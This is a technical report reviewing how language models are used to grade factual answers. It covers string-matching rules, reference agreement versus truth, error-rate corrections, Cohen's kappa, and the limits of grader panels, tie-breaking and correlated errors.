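# Prompting and ensembling methods for LLM graders of factual answers, and how they fail

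## How a language model grades a factual answer, and how its errors are measured

Factual question answering means answering short questions that have a checkable answer, such as who won a match or when a law took effect. Researchers use it to measure how much a language model knows and how often it invents things. A benchmark for the task is a list of questions, each with one or more *reference answers*, which the dataset records as correct. Two of the most widely used benchmarks are Natural Questions, drawn from real search engine queries, and TriviaQA, drawn from trivia and quiz-league websites.

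Scoring a model means deciding whether each answer it gives, the *candidate answer*, is right. People do this well but slowly, and they cost money, so another language model now usually does it. This report calls that model the *grader*; many papers call it a "judge" or an "autorater".

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up. The prompt contains a question (which Australian did Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon singles title in 2003?), the reference answers (Mark Philippoussis), the candidate answer, and an instruction to output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". A program divides the number of "correct" verdicts by the number of questions to get the accuracy reported in the results table.

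### What string matching misses

The older method, *exact match*, needs no language model. A program lowercases the text, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts a candidate only if it is then identical to one of the references. This works tolerably for systems that copy a short phrase from a passage, but badly for models that write sentences.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people regrade the answers of twelve systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model answering from memory, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. The ranking also changed. EMDR², a retrieval system, led under exact match with 53.2%. Under human judgment it scored 73.1%, below the 75.8% for a version of InstructGPT with 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt.

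Exact match rejected 493 candidates that the human markers accepted. Half of these differed from the reference only in wording, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or a full sentence containing the right year. Another 15% differed in precision, such as "1960" versus "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that exact match penalised Cohere's Command models just for writing dates the British or Canadian way when the references used the American order.

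Longer reference lists help up to a point. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) added aliases from knowledge bases as extra references, and exact-match scores rose on all three benchmarks tested. But some questions have no closed list of answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". About a fifth of the misses that Kamalloo and colleagues catalogued came from list-style questions. One of these asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its references left out the Postal Service.

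A looser rule, *contains*, accepts a candidate if a reference appears anywhere inside it. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, the chat version of Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% by exact match, 46.25% by *contains* and 56.5% with a human marker. GPT-4 Turbo scored 58.25%, 70% and 91.5%, so even its *contains* score was more than 20 points below its score from the human marker.

The contains rule also accepts some wrong answers. If the reference is "Texas", the candidate "California, well ahead of Texas" passes. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact match and the contains rule with human labels on 141 answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, while the contains rule rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The sample of wrong answers is small, but the difference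 is in the expected direction.

Small models trained to recognise equivalent answers close part of the gap. A large language model can close more of it because it has *parametric knowledge*, which is knowledge learned in training rather than given in the prompt. It may know, for instance, that Jicheng and Peking are both former names of Beijing. But early LLM graders were not always more accurate than simpler methods. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a plain yes or no. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 93.6% of the short answers from a retrieval system, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long answers, where the contains rule agreed with humans on 82.3%.

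### Agreement with the reference, or truth

"Is this answer correct?" can mean two things. *Reference agreement* is whether the candidate answer has the same meaning as the reference answer, even if the reference is false. *Factual correctness* is whether the candidate is true and answers the question, whether or not it agrees with the reference. The two coincide on most questions, so the difference is easy to overlook.

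When a reference answer goes out of date, a factually correct answer can disagree with it. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, point to a 2023 dataset that gives China as the world's most populous country. The answer is now India. Rejecting "India" is an error for a grader meant to check facts, but not for one meant only to check agreement with the reference.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such cases in five benchmarks. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and used a search pipeline to find the current answers. As of July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the references for these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. On 17% to 24% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the reference contradicted. The pipeline was right on about 90% of the items that people checked, so these percentages are approximate,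 and they apply only to time-sensitive questions.

Other references were wrong from the start. A grading prompt by Verga and colleagues includes a Natural Questions item about who played Ben Stone's son in the television series *Law & Order*. The reference is Michael Moriarty, who played Ben Stone himself. The candidate answer correctly names Philip Winchester and mentions that Moriarty played the father. The contains rule would accept this answer because it includes Moriarty's name, and a fact-checker would accept it because it is correct. Verga and colleagues label it "False", which is the right verdict when the grader is judging agreement with the reference.

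Human labels differ in the same way. Verga and colleagues had annotators decide whether the candidate contained the meaning of the reference. Wang and colleagues knowingly kept some references with factual errors and marked answers against them. Kamalloo and colleagues showed annotators only a question and an answer, without saying whether the answer was a reference, and let them use a search engine. Any claim that a grader "agrees with humans" therefore depends on which labels were used, because the same verdicts could match one set well and another poorly.

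Someone must still decide how closely an answer has to match the reference to count as correct. Thakur and colleagues told their annotators to reject "December" where the reference is "December 20". Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both the year and the full date for the flag question. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes, from an exact match down to a contradiction, with separate classes for a right answer that adds true detail and a right answer that adds something false. A grader with only two possible verdicts has to divide these classes between them, and how it does so depends largely on the prompt.

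### Ways to improve a grader

The easiest thing to change is the grader's instructions. Verga and colleagues use a standard prompt in which differently formatted dates, missing middle names and alternative spellings all count as the same. Longer instructions do not help every model. When Thakur and colleagues lengthened their prompt from about 45 tokens to 301, their three strongest graders moved slightly closer to the human verdicts and the others moved away from them.

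*Few-shot examples* are graded examples placed in the prompt before the item to be graded. They show the grader which answers count as correct instead of describing the standard. With *chain of thought*, the grader writes out its reasoning before its verdict instead of outputting only one word.

Other methods collect more than one verdict. *Self-consistency* means sampling the same model several times and taking the most common verdict. This can remove random errors, but not errors the model makes on every run. A *panel* has several different models grade the same answer and combines their verdicts by a vote or an average. People use panels in the hope that models from different developers make different mistakes.

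The remaining methods change the information the grader receives. A prompt can supply one *reference*, a list of them, or none, in which case the grader relies on its parametric knowledge. Thakur and colleagues found that the smaller graders tended to accept an answer more readily when the matching reference came early in the list. A prompt can also include *retrieved evidence*, which is passages from a search that the grader can check the candidate against. References make a grader more likely to judge whether the candidate agrees with them, while evidence makes it more likely to judge whether the candidate is true, so a method that helps with one target can hurt with the other.

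### Lenient errors, strict errors and the reported score

A grader with two verdicts can make a *lenient error*, accepting a wrong answer (a false positive), or a *strict error*, rejecting a correct one (a false negative). Both occur even in easy cases. When Thakur and colleagues submitted the reference answer word for word as the candidate, some graders sometimes rejected it. When they submitted just "Yes" or "Sure", whatever the question, Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of these answers.

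Let *p* be the true accuracy of the model under test, that is, the share of its answers that are correct. Let *s* be the strict rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *l* the lenient rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and these come from two places. Correct answers make up a fraction *p* of the total, and a fraction 1 − *s* of them get through. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p*, and a fraction *l* of them get through. So:

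measured score = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*l*

Take *p* = 0.60, *s* = 0.15 and *l* = 0.05. For 1,000 answers the counts are:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All answers | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

The measured score is 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53, seven points below the true score. Of the grader's 110 errors, 20 were lenient, so its *leniency share* (the share of errors that are lenient) is 18%. Its lenient rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 5%. The leniency share depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers as well as on the grader. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same grader would have had a leniency share of under 4%, with the same 5% lenient rate.

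The two kinds of error cancel only when *p* equals *l*/(*l* + *s*), which is 0.25 here. The measured score is too high when *p* is below that point and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with *l* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, where the grader overstates the accuracy of any model whose *p* is below 0.75. The effect is milder for Llama-3 70B, a real grader. Estimates published by Thakur and colleagues imply that its lenient rate is about 12% and its strict rate about 1%. It gave the nine models in their test an average score of 72.4%, compared with 69.8% from the human marker.

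Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between models. With the rates in the worked example, a true gap of ten points is measured as eight, because the slope of the formula is 1 − *s* − *l* = 0.80. Changing the grading prompt can move a reported score by several points even when the model under test stays the same.

If *s* and *l* are known, the formula runs backwards:

*p* = (measured score − *l*) / (1 − *s* − *l*)

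In the example, the correction gives (0.53 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.60, the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and medical researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders.

The correction needs human labels for both correct and wrong answers. People and the grader mark the same sample of candidates. The grader's marks on the candidates that people call correct give an estimate of *s*, and its marks on those they call wrong give an estimate of leniency, *l*. People must also label the property that the score is meant to measure. If they label agreement with the reference, their labels cannot correct a score meant to measure truth.

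If people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the worked example, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% interval of nearly six points either side of 0.60, however many more answers the grader marked. Most of that uncertainty comes from *s*, and their rule for dividing the labels would put about two-thirds of them on correct answers. This is a modest gain over having people mark 200 randomly chosen answers without a grader, which would give an interval of about seven points either side. With a weaker grader the gain disappears. On Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer, none of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human marking alone. The correction should do better in factual grading, because checking a name against an answer key is much easier than choosing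 between two chatbot responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unreliable as its denominator, 1 − *s* − *l*, approaches zero, because small errors in the estimated rates then cause large errors in the result. The denominator measures how well the grader separates correct answers from wrong ones. Comparisons between models carry a further risk if researchers label only one model's answers and reuse the resulting error rates for another. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one grader's denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Fiedler reports a case in which reusing labels gave a confidently negative difference between two models when the true difference was positive.

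A grader's error rate can differ between the models it grades for ordinary reasons, such as the length of their answers. Kamalloo and colleagues also used InstructGPT as a grader, and had it grade two versions of InstructGPT, one prompted without sample questions and one with them. It marked 77.1% of the first version's answers correct and 67.8% of the second's, while human annotators marked 71.4% and 75.8% correct. The version without samples wrote long answers padded with extra claims. The annotators found 47 wrong answers containing claims they could not trace to any source, and the InstructGPT grader marked 30 of them correct. GPT-4, used as the grader, marked 9 correct.

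A poor grader can still rank models well if its errors affect them all about equally. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, the contains rule understated every model's accuracy by more than ten points, yet its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99. Those models had all seen the same five short sample answers, which probably kept their own answers similar in style.

### Cohen's kappa

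The simplest way to check a grader is to count how often its verdicts match a human's. This count can mislead when most answers are correct. If people judge 90 of 100 answers to be correct, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 incorrect answers.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

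Chance agreement is the product of the shares of answers that the two raters accept, plus the product of the shares that they reject. For the grader that accepts everything, this is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. The observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. Another grader also agrees on 90 answers but makes five errors of each kind. Its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, while noting that opinions vary.

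Kappa depends on the dataset as well as the grader. The grader in the worked example, with *s* = 0.15 and *l* = 0.05, has a kappa of 0.78 when 60% of the answers are correct. When 90% are correct, its kappa drops to 0.51, although both error rates are unchanged. This makes it hard to compare kappas measured on different benchmarks or on answers from models of very different strength.

One criticism of kappa is that it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, so when a grader is more generous than people, kappa attributes some of that generosity to chance. For this reason, Thakur and colleagues switched to Scott's pi, which assumes one shared acceptance rate for both raters. The two measures are equal when the raters accept equally often, and they stay close when agreement is high. Both separate graders better than raw agreement does. For example, Llama-3 8B agreed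 with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59, and it gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B a score of 82.75%, compared with 56.5% from the human marker.

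## Small panels against GPT-4: voting, tie-breaking and the instruction not to overthink

In 2024, researchers who wanted a language model to grade answers usually chose GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere objected that GPT-4 was expensive and that a single grader may favour its own answers or those of closely related models. They proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model grades the answer without seeing the other verdicts, and the majority decides.

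Human annotation projects have long pooled the judgments of several markers, and other researchers had already used several large models together to compare pairs of chatbot responses. The new claim was that three cheap models could grade better than one expensive one.

### The panel's scores

The models under test answered each question with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in their prompts. Professional annotators read each question, reference and answer, and decided whether the answer contained the meaning of the reference. Three people marked each of the 688 answers to Natural Questions and the 784 answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article. One person marked each of the 316 TriviaQA answers. The table gives each grader's Cohen's kappa with these labels.

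| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Contains rule | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beats GPT-4 on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on Natural Questions. It beats its best member by much less, with a kappa 0.014 higher on Natural Questions and 0.004 higher on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA its kappa is 0.006 lower than Haiku's. If people accepted about 70% of the Natural Questions answers, the 0.014 difference corresponds to about four of the 688 answers, while the gap to GPT-4 corresponds to about 39.

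Verga and colleagues also graded two sets of answers for which the models under test had to run several searches. The best single member scored slightly higher than the full panel on both. Haiku scored 0.898 against the panel's 0.896 on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions written to need more than one search. Command R scored 0.886 against the panel's 0.871 on HotpotQA.

A panel still helps someone who does not know in advance which model will grade best. Haiku was the strongest member on three of the five sets of answers and Command R on the other two. Average kappa across all five was 0.861 for the panel, 0.853 for Haiku alone and 0.844 for Command R alone. The panel therefore beat Haiku by less than 0.01 and required two extra calls per answer.

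The panel helped more with comparisons between models. On the multi-search questions, Verga and colleagues subtracted the accuracy that people gave each model from the accuracy that each grader gave it. These differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5. On Bamboogle, models that also served as graders gave themselves more generous scores than any other grader did. A vote reduces that bias, because the other two members did not write the answer. At the time, the whole panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

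### Telling GPT-4 not to overthink

GPT-4 was the most capable grader in the test, but on Natural Questions it agreed with people less than the contains rule did. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its parametric knowledge to decide whether an answer was true, when the task was closer to fuzzy string matching. They rewrote its prompt to test this.

The standard prompt for Natural Questions had one line of instructions and ten graded examples. The team sampled the examples from human-labelled answers, with at least one accepted and one rejected answer from each model family and at least one label that went against the contains rule. They tried prompts with 8, 10 and 16 examples and kept the one with the best average agreement across all the graders on a held-out sample, so it may not have been the best one for GPT-4.

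GPT-4's kappa was 0.518 without examples and 0.627 with the ten examples. Removing the instruction line but keeping the examples gave 0.594, so most of the improvement came from the examples. Moving the instruction into a separate system message gave 0.637. Presenting the same examples as chat turns gave only 0.561, which lost more than half of the improvement.

The best variant reached 0.725. Its new instruction tells the grader to accept an answer that contains the meaning of the reference and to ignore whether the answer is true in the real world. It also includes the line "No need to overthink this task". The new wording accounted for about 0.07 of the gain, and small formatting changes for the other 0.03.

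The other graders reacted very differently to the same prompt:

| Grader on Natural Questions | Standard prompt | "Don't overthink" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.687 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.509 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.699 |

GPT-3.5's performance fell below that of the contains rule, which lowered the panel's performance too. An instruction that improves one grader can make another worse, even one from the same developer, so a panel may need a separate prompt for each member.

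Overthinking may not have been GPT-4's problem. The new instruction discouraged outside knowledge, but it also gave GPT-4 almost exactly the question that the annotators had answered. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4 judged whether the answer was correct by comparison with the reference, whereas the annotators had judged whether the answer contained the reference. Some of the gain may have come from this closer match. None of the variants separates the two explanations.

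In either case, the gain is in agreement with the reference. The labels follow the reference even when it is wrong, as in the *Law & Order* item among the ten examples. In a stranger case from the TriviaQA prompt, the reference for a question about which country beat the Ivory Coast to win football's Africa Cup of Nations is "health care in zambia". A grader that ignores real-world facts will agree well with labels of this kind. If the labels recorded truth, the same instruction would probably make the grader less accurate, because it tells the grader to ignore evidence that would show that a reference is wrong.

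Even the labels do not always follow the containment rule. In another TriviaQA example, the question asks for the more common name of the Poor Ladies of San Damiano, a religious order. The candidate correctly gives "Poor Clares" and lists several older names, including the reference, "Franciscan Clarist Order", but the label is "False". Inconsistencies like this limit how high any grader's kappa can be.

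### How much of the lead was the prompt

On Natural Questions, the panel led GPT-4 by 0.136 when both used the standard prompt. Giving GPT-4 its tuned prompt cut the lead to 0.038, so the prompt accounted for about 70% of it. With the tuned prompt for both, GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.725 to the panel's 0.699.

In the fairest comparison, where each side uses the prompt that suits it, the panel still leads by 0.038, or about 11 answers out of 688. That lead could be slightly too small or too large. Haiku did a little better with the new prompt, so a panel with individually chosen prompts might have scored higher than 0.763. GPT-4's 0.725 may also be too high, because it is the best of six variants and Verga and colleagues do not mention using a separate sample to choose among them. They report no tuned GPT-4 prompt for TriviaQA or HotpotQA, where the panel's leads of 0.065 and 0.037 might also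 have shrunk with one.

The panel's main advantage is therefore its price. Three small models matched or slightly beat GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost, but the headline gap on Natural Questions reflects GPT-4's prompt more than the benefit of voting.

### Three graders with a reference

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) tested a similar panel with a plainer prompt. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B wrote the answers and also graded them. Each grader received the question, the reference and the answer, with no worked examples, and returned "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. Three graduate students marked the same answers, and their majority verdict served as the human label.

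The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Three models and three datasets gave nine sets of 100 answers. The vote's kappa was higher than its best member's on five sets, equal on two and lower on two.

The worse of the two losses came on Llama's answers to TriviaQA. The vote's kappa was 0.79, below Mistral's 0.86 and GPT-3.5's 0.82. Llama, grading its own answers, scored 0.69. These figures imply about three errors for Mistral, four for GPT-3.5, eight for Llama and five for the vote. A weak grader can lower the vote's score this way when it makes the same mistake as one of the stronger graders, because together they outvote the grader that was right.

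With only 100 answers per set, one verdict can change kappa substantially. People accepted 96 of Llama's HotpotQA answers and the vote accepted 95. The vote's kappa of 0.88 corresponds to one disagreement with the human verdicts, and GPT-3.5's 0.71 on the same answers corresponds to three.

Scores from the vote were never higher than the human scores. They were at most three points lower on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on TruthfulQA Llama scored 48% by the vote and 55% by human annotation. One disputed answer concerned Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon. The candidate wrote "one small step for man", which the annotators accepted and the graders rejected because the full version has "a man". Badshah and Sajjad count this in the graders' favour, although it is an error of excessive strictness when measured against the human label.

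They also varied the prompt, using Mistral's TruthfulQA answers. With the original prompt, the graders' kappas were 0.72 for Mistral, 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for Llama, and the vote's was 0.79. A more detailed prompt told the graders to accept an answer only if it was literally true of the real world and supported by reliable public evidence. The three graders' kappas fell to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.66 respectively.

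This is the opposite of the "don't overthink" result, but both support the same conclusion. The students had marked answers mainly by whether they agreed with the reference, so telling the graders to judge truth moved their verdicts away from the students' labels. The vote's score fell by 0.06 to 0.73, the same drop as GPT-3.5's and a smaller one than Mistral's or Llama's. The vote's lead over the best member grew from 0.02 to 0.07, which suggests that the detailed prompt made the graders err on different answers. With 100 answers, these changes amount to between three and eight verdicts per grader.

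Five runs of the original prompt at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, gave varying explanations but the same verdicts, so self-consistency would not have helped there.

### Calling a third grader only to break a tie

A panel of three triples the number of calls. To avoid some of these calls, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 70B to grade every answer. GPT-3.5 grades an answer only when they disagree, and the majority verdict is final. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) presents the method under a new name, short for "Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting".

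The new name fits better than DAFE, in which the "A" stands for arbitration. GPT-3.5 breaks ties without the earlier verdicts or their explanations, whereas "arbitration" suggests a judge who hears both sides before ruling. Badshah and Sajjad write that the tie-breaker "independently produces a verdict", and the grading prompt they define contains only the question, the answer and the reference.

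For yes/no verdicts, this makes the method identical to a three-way majority vote. When Mistral and Llama agree, their two votes are a majority, so GPT-3.5 could not change the outcome. When they disagree, GPT-3.5 decides the outcome, as it would in a full panel. The methods would no longer be equivalent if GPT-3.5 could read the other verdicts, because it might then follow the more persuasive explanation instead of grading the answer afresh.

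The average number of calls per answer is 2 plus the share of answers on which the first two graders disagree. If they agree 90% of the time, that is 2.1 calls instead of 3, or 30% fewer. In the DAFE experiments, five models answered 300 questions from each of five datasets. The first two graders, Mistral and Llama, disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers, which gives 2.18 calls per answer, or 27% fewer. Badshah and Sajjad quote a reduction of 82–94%, but that figure covers only calls to the tie-breaker. The cost can fall by more than 27% if the tie-breaker is the most expensive of the three models.

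Disagreement was 8% on HotpotQA and 36% on FreshQA, a benchmark of questions about current events and questions with false premises. On GPT-3.5's FreshQA answers it reached 44%, which means an average of 2.44 calls per answer.

Badshah and Sajjad also ran the full three-way vote with the same models and compared it with DAFE. The two should have matched exactly, since the same three verdicts produce the same majority under either procedure. They nearly did in most cases, but on Mixtral's TriviaQA answers the full vote had a kappa of 0.90 and DAFE had 0.76, a difference of about seven answers in 300. Either the verdicts differed between the two runs or there is a mistake in the reported figures. Badshah and Sajjad attribute such gaps to cases where both the first two graders and the tie-breaker were wrong, but those errors would have affected both procedures equally.

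### Mistakes that never reach the tie-breaker

Voting helped far more here than it had for Verga's team. Badshah and Sajjad report kappas for 16 sets of answers, and DAFE beat the best of its three members on every set, by 0.014 to 0.139, with an average of 0.068.

The reason appears to be that Mistral and Llama rarely made the same mistake. When they do, they agree, so GPT-3.5 never grades the answer. On the 300 TriviaQA answers written by Llama, the published kappas and acceptance rates imply that Llama made 19 grading errors and Mistral made 40. They disagreed on 51 answers, and exactly one of them was wrong each time, which accounts for 51 of the 59 errors. The other eight must come from four answers that both graders got wrong.

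The same calculation for all four models with reported TriviaQA kappas gives nine shared errors in 1,200 answers. If the two graders' errors were unrelated, chance would produce about ten. This is close to the ideal case for a vote, and a panel whose members tend to fail on the same answers would gain less. Collecting all three verdicts every time would not correct the shared errors, because two wrong votes would still outvote the third.

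Some errors were clearly specific to one grader. For a question about which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles, both the reference and the candidate answer were Hermann Müller. Mistral 7B rejected the answer on the grounds that Müller had been chancellor and that Gustav Stresemann had signed. So a small model, too, can override a reference with its own information, which in this case was wrong. A vote fixes such an error as long as the other graders don't make it too.

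In the DAFE experiments, a single GPT-4o grader had a macro-F1 of 0.784 on GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, against 0.887 for DAFE. (Macro-F1 scores a grader separately on correct and wrong answers and averages the two, so the rarer kind counts equally.) But Badshah and Sajjad report no attempt to tune GPT-4o's prompt, a weakness shared with the original comparison with GPT-4. Given the experience with GPT-4, it is hard to tell how much of the gap would remain after tuning.

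Their results on explanations are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier TruthfulQA test, a prompt that allowed only "True" or "False" barely changed GPT-3.5's kappa (0.69 instead of 0.68). In the DAFE tests, removing the explanation cut its kappa from 0.95 to 0.72, and 13% of its verdicts changed between repeated runs. Yet whether GPT-3.5 wrote its reasoning before or after the verdict made no significant difference. If the reasoning improved the verdicts, writing it first should have helped, because a model cannot use an explanation it has not yet written. The instruction to explain may make a grader more consistent in some other way, or one of these small tests may be a fluke. Three worked examples added about two points of macro-F1, but GPT-3.5 then tended to copy their reasoning even when a question needed a different approach.

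### Dropping the answers that graders dispute

Researchers can leave out answers that graders disagree on instead of settling the dispute. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this when it tested whether 13 models answer consistently when a question is reworded. Its factual questions came from TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short questions with a single answer. Four graders, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A label counted only if at least three of the four graders agreed on it, including both OpenAI models.

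This rule is stricter than a majority vote because each OpenAI model can veto a label. If GPT-3.5 alone disagrees, the label does not count, even though the other three graders agree. The rule should remove many careless errors, but it cannot remove errors that the graders share.

Keeping only the answers on which graders agree can bias a model's score even when every label kept is right. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and the graders agree on 95% of the correct answers but only 80% of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 57 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%. If the graders agreed less often on correct answers than on wrong ones, the score would be too low. The score is unbiased only when the filter keeps the same share of both.

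The FreshQA figures in the DAFE experiments show how large the effect can be. The acceptance rates of Mistral and Llama and the number of times they disagreed determine how many answers both accepted and how many both rejected. The table shows what would have happened if Badshah and Sajjad had dropped the disputed answers instead of sending them to a tie-breaker.

| Model under test | Answers kept, of 300 | Score on kept answers | Human score on all 300 |
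|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 181 | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 188 | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 167 | 81.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 206 | 79.6% | 77.7% |

The filter would have raised DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 by about 11 points each and left Mixtral's score almost unchanged, moving Mixtral from first place to third. The published macro-F1 scores imply that only two to six of the kept labels are wrong for each model. Nearly all of the distortion comes from the answers the filter removes. People had accepted only a little over half of the disputed answers from DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, so removing them would have made both models look better. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because the human scores are surprisingly high for models whose training ended before some of the events in the questions.

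A filter also skews pooled results, because it removes more answers from hard datasets than from easy ones and so shifts the average towards the easy ones. The three graders in *Reference-Guided Verdict* were unanimous on 91–96% of HotpotQA answers but on only 72–75% of TruthfulQA answers. Requiring unanimity would have discarded more than a quarter of Mistral's TruthfulQA answers.

In a study of consistency, the bias can run in either direction. Faghih and colleagues call a model inconsistent on a question if different wordings of it receive different labels. Graders are most likely to disagree about borderline answers, which are also the most likely to change label between wordings. Dropping these answers can therefore hide real inconsistency in the model, while keeping them would count some of the graders' inconsistency as the model's. Knowing what share of labels the rule removed would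 help readers judge which effect is larger, but Faghih and colleagues don't report it.

They do report how much a similar filter discards when applied to the reworded questions themselves. For a set of school mathematics problems, they first kept a rewording if it passed some automatic checks and GPT-4.1-mini judged that it meant the same as the original. That left an average of 8.44 rewordings per question. Requiring GPT-5 to agree as well cut this to 7.30, and requiring GPT-5.4-mini instead cut it to 4.37. Agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% under the stricter approach, and the main findings held. How much a filter discards can therefore depend heavily on which model is added to it.

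A researcher who drops disputed answers can at least show how much they could affect accuracy, by counting them all as wrong and then all as right. For GPT-3.5 on FreshQA, accuracy ranges from 45% to 90%. With a range that wide, another grader or a person needs to settle the disputed answers.

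## Nine graders that make the same mistakes

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three graders each mark 90% of answers correctly and make mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With nine such graders, this rises to 99.9%, and adding more brings it closer to 100%.

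The argument fails if the mistakes are not independent. If three graders go wrong on exactly the same answers, their majority is still right only 90% of the time, so the second and third verdicts add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere between independent and identical mistakes. The three-model panel of Verga and colleagues looks closer to identical, since it beat its best member by less than 0.01 of kappa on average.

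### Counting effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. The nine models came from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and the most common label counted as correct.

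For each model, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two of these *error vectors* is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. On 1,000 items from MNLI, one of the three inference datasets, the correlation averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs of models. The models were wrong on about 32% of these items, so at this correlation, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time.

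A formula from survey statistics, published by Leslie Kish in 1965, turns the average correlation *r* and the number of graders *k* into *effective votes*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. If each grader's error has variance *v* and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *k* errors has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of effective votes. This number describes how much the panel's average error varies, but does not by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

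As *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/*r*, which is 2.56 here, so adding more models with the same average correlation could never bring it to three. On average, three models drawn from the panel give 1.69 effective votes and five give 1.96, and the remaining four add only 0.22 in total.

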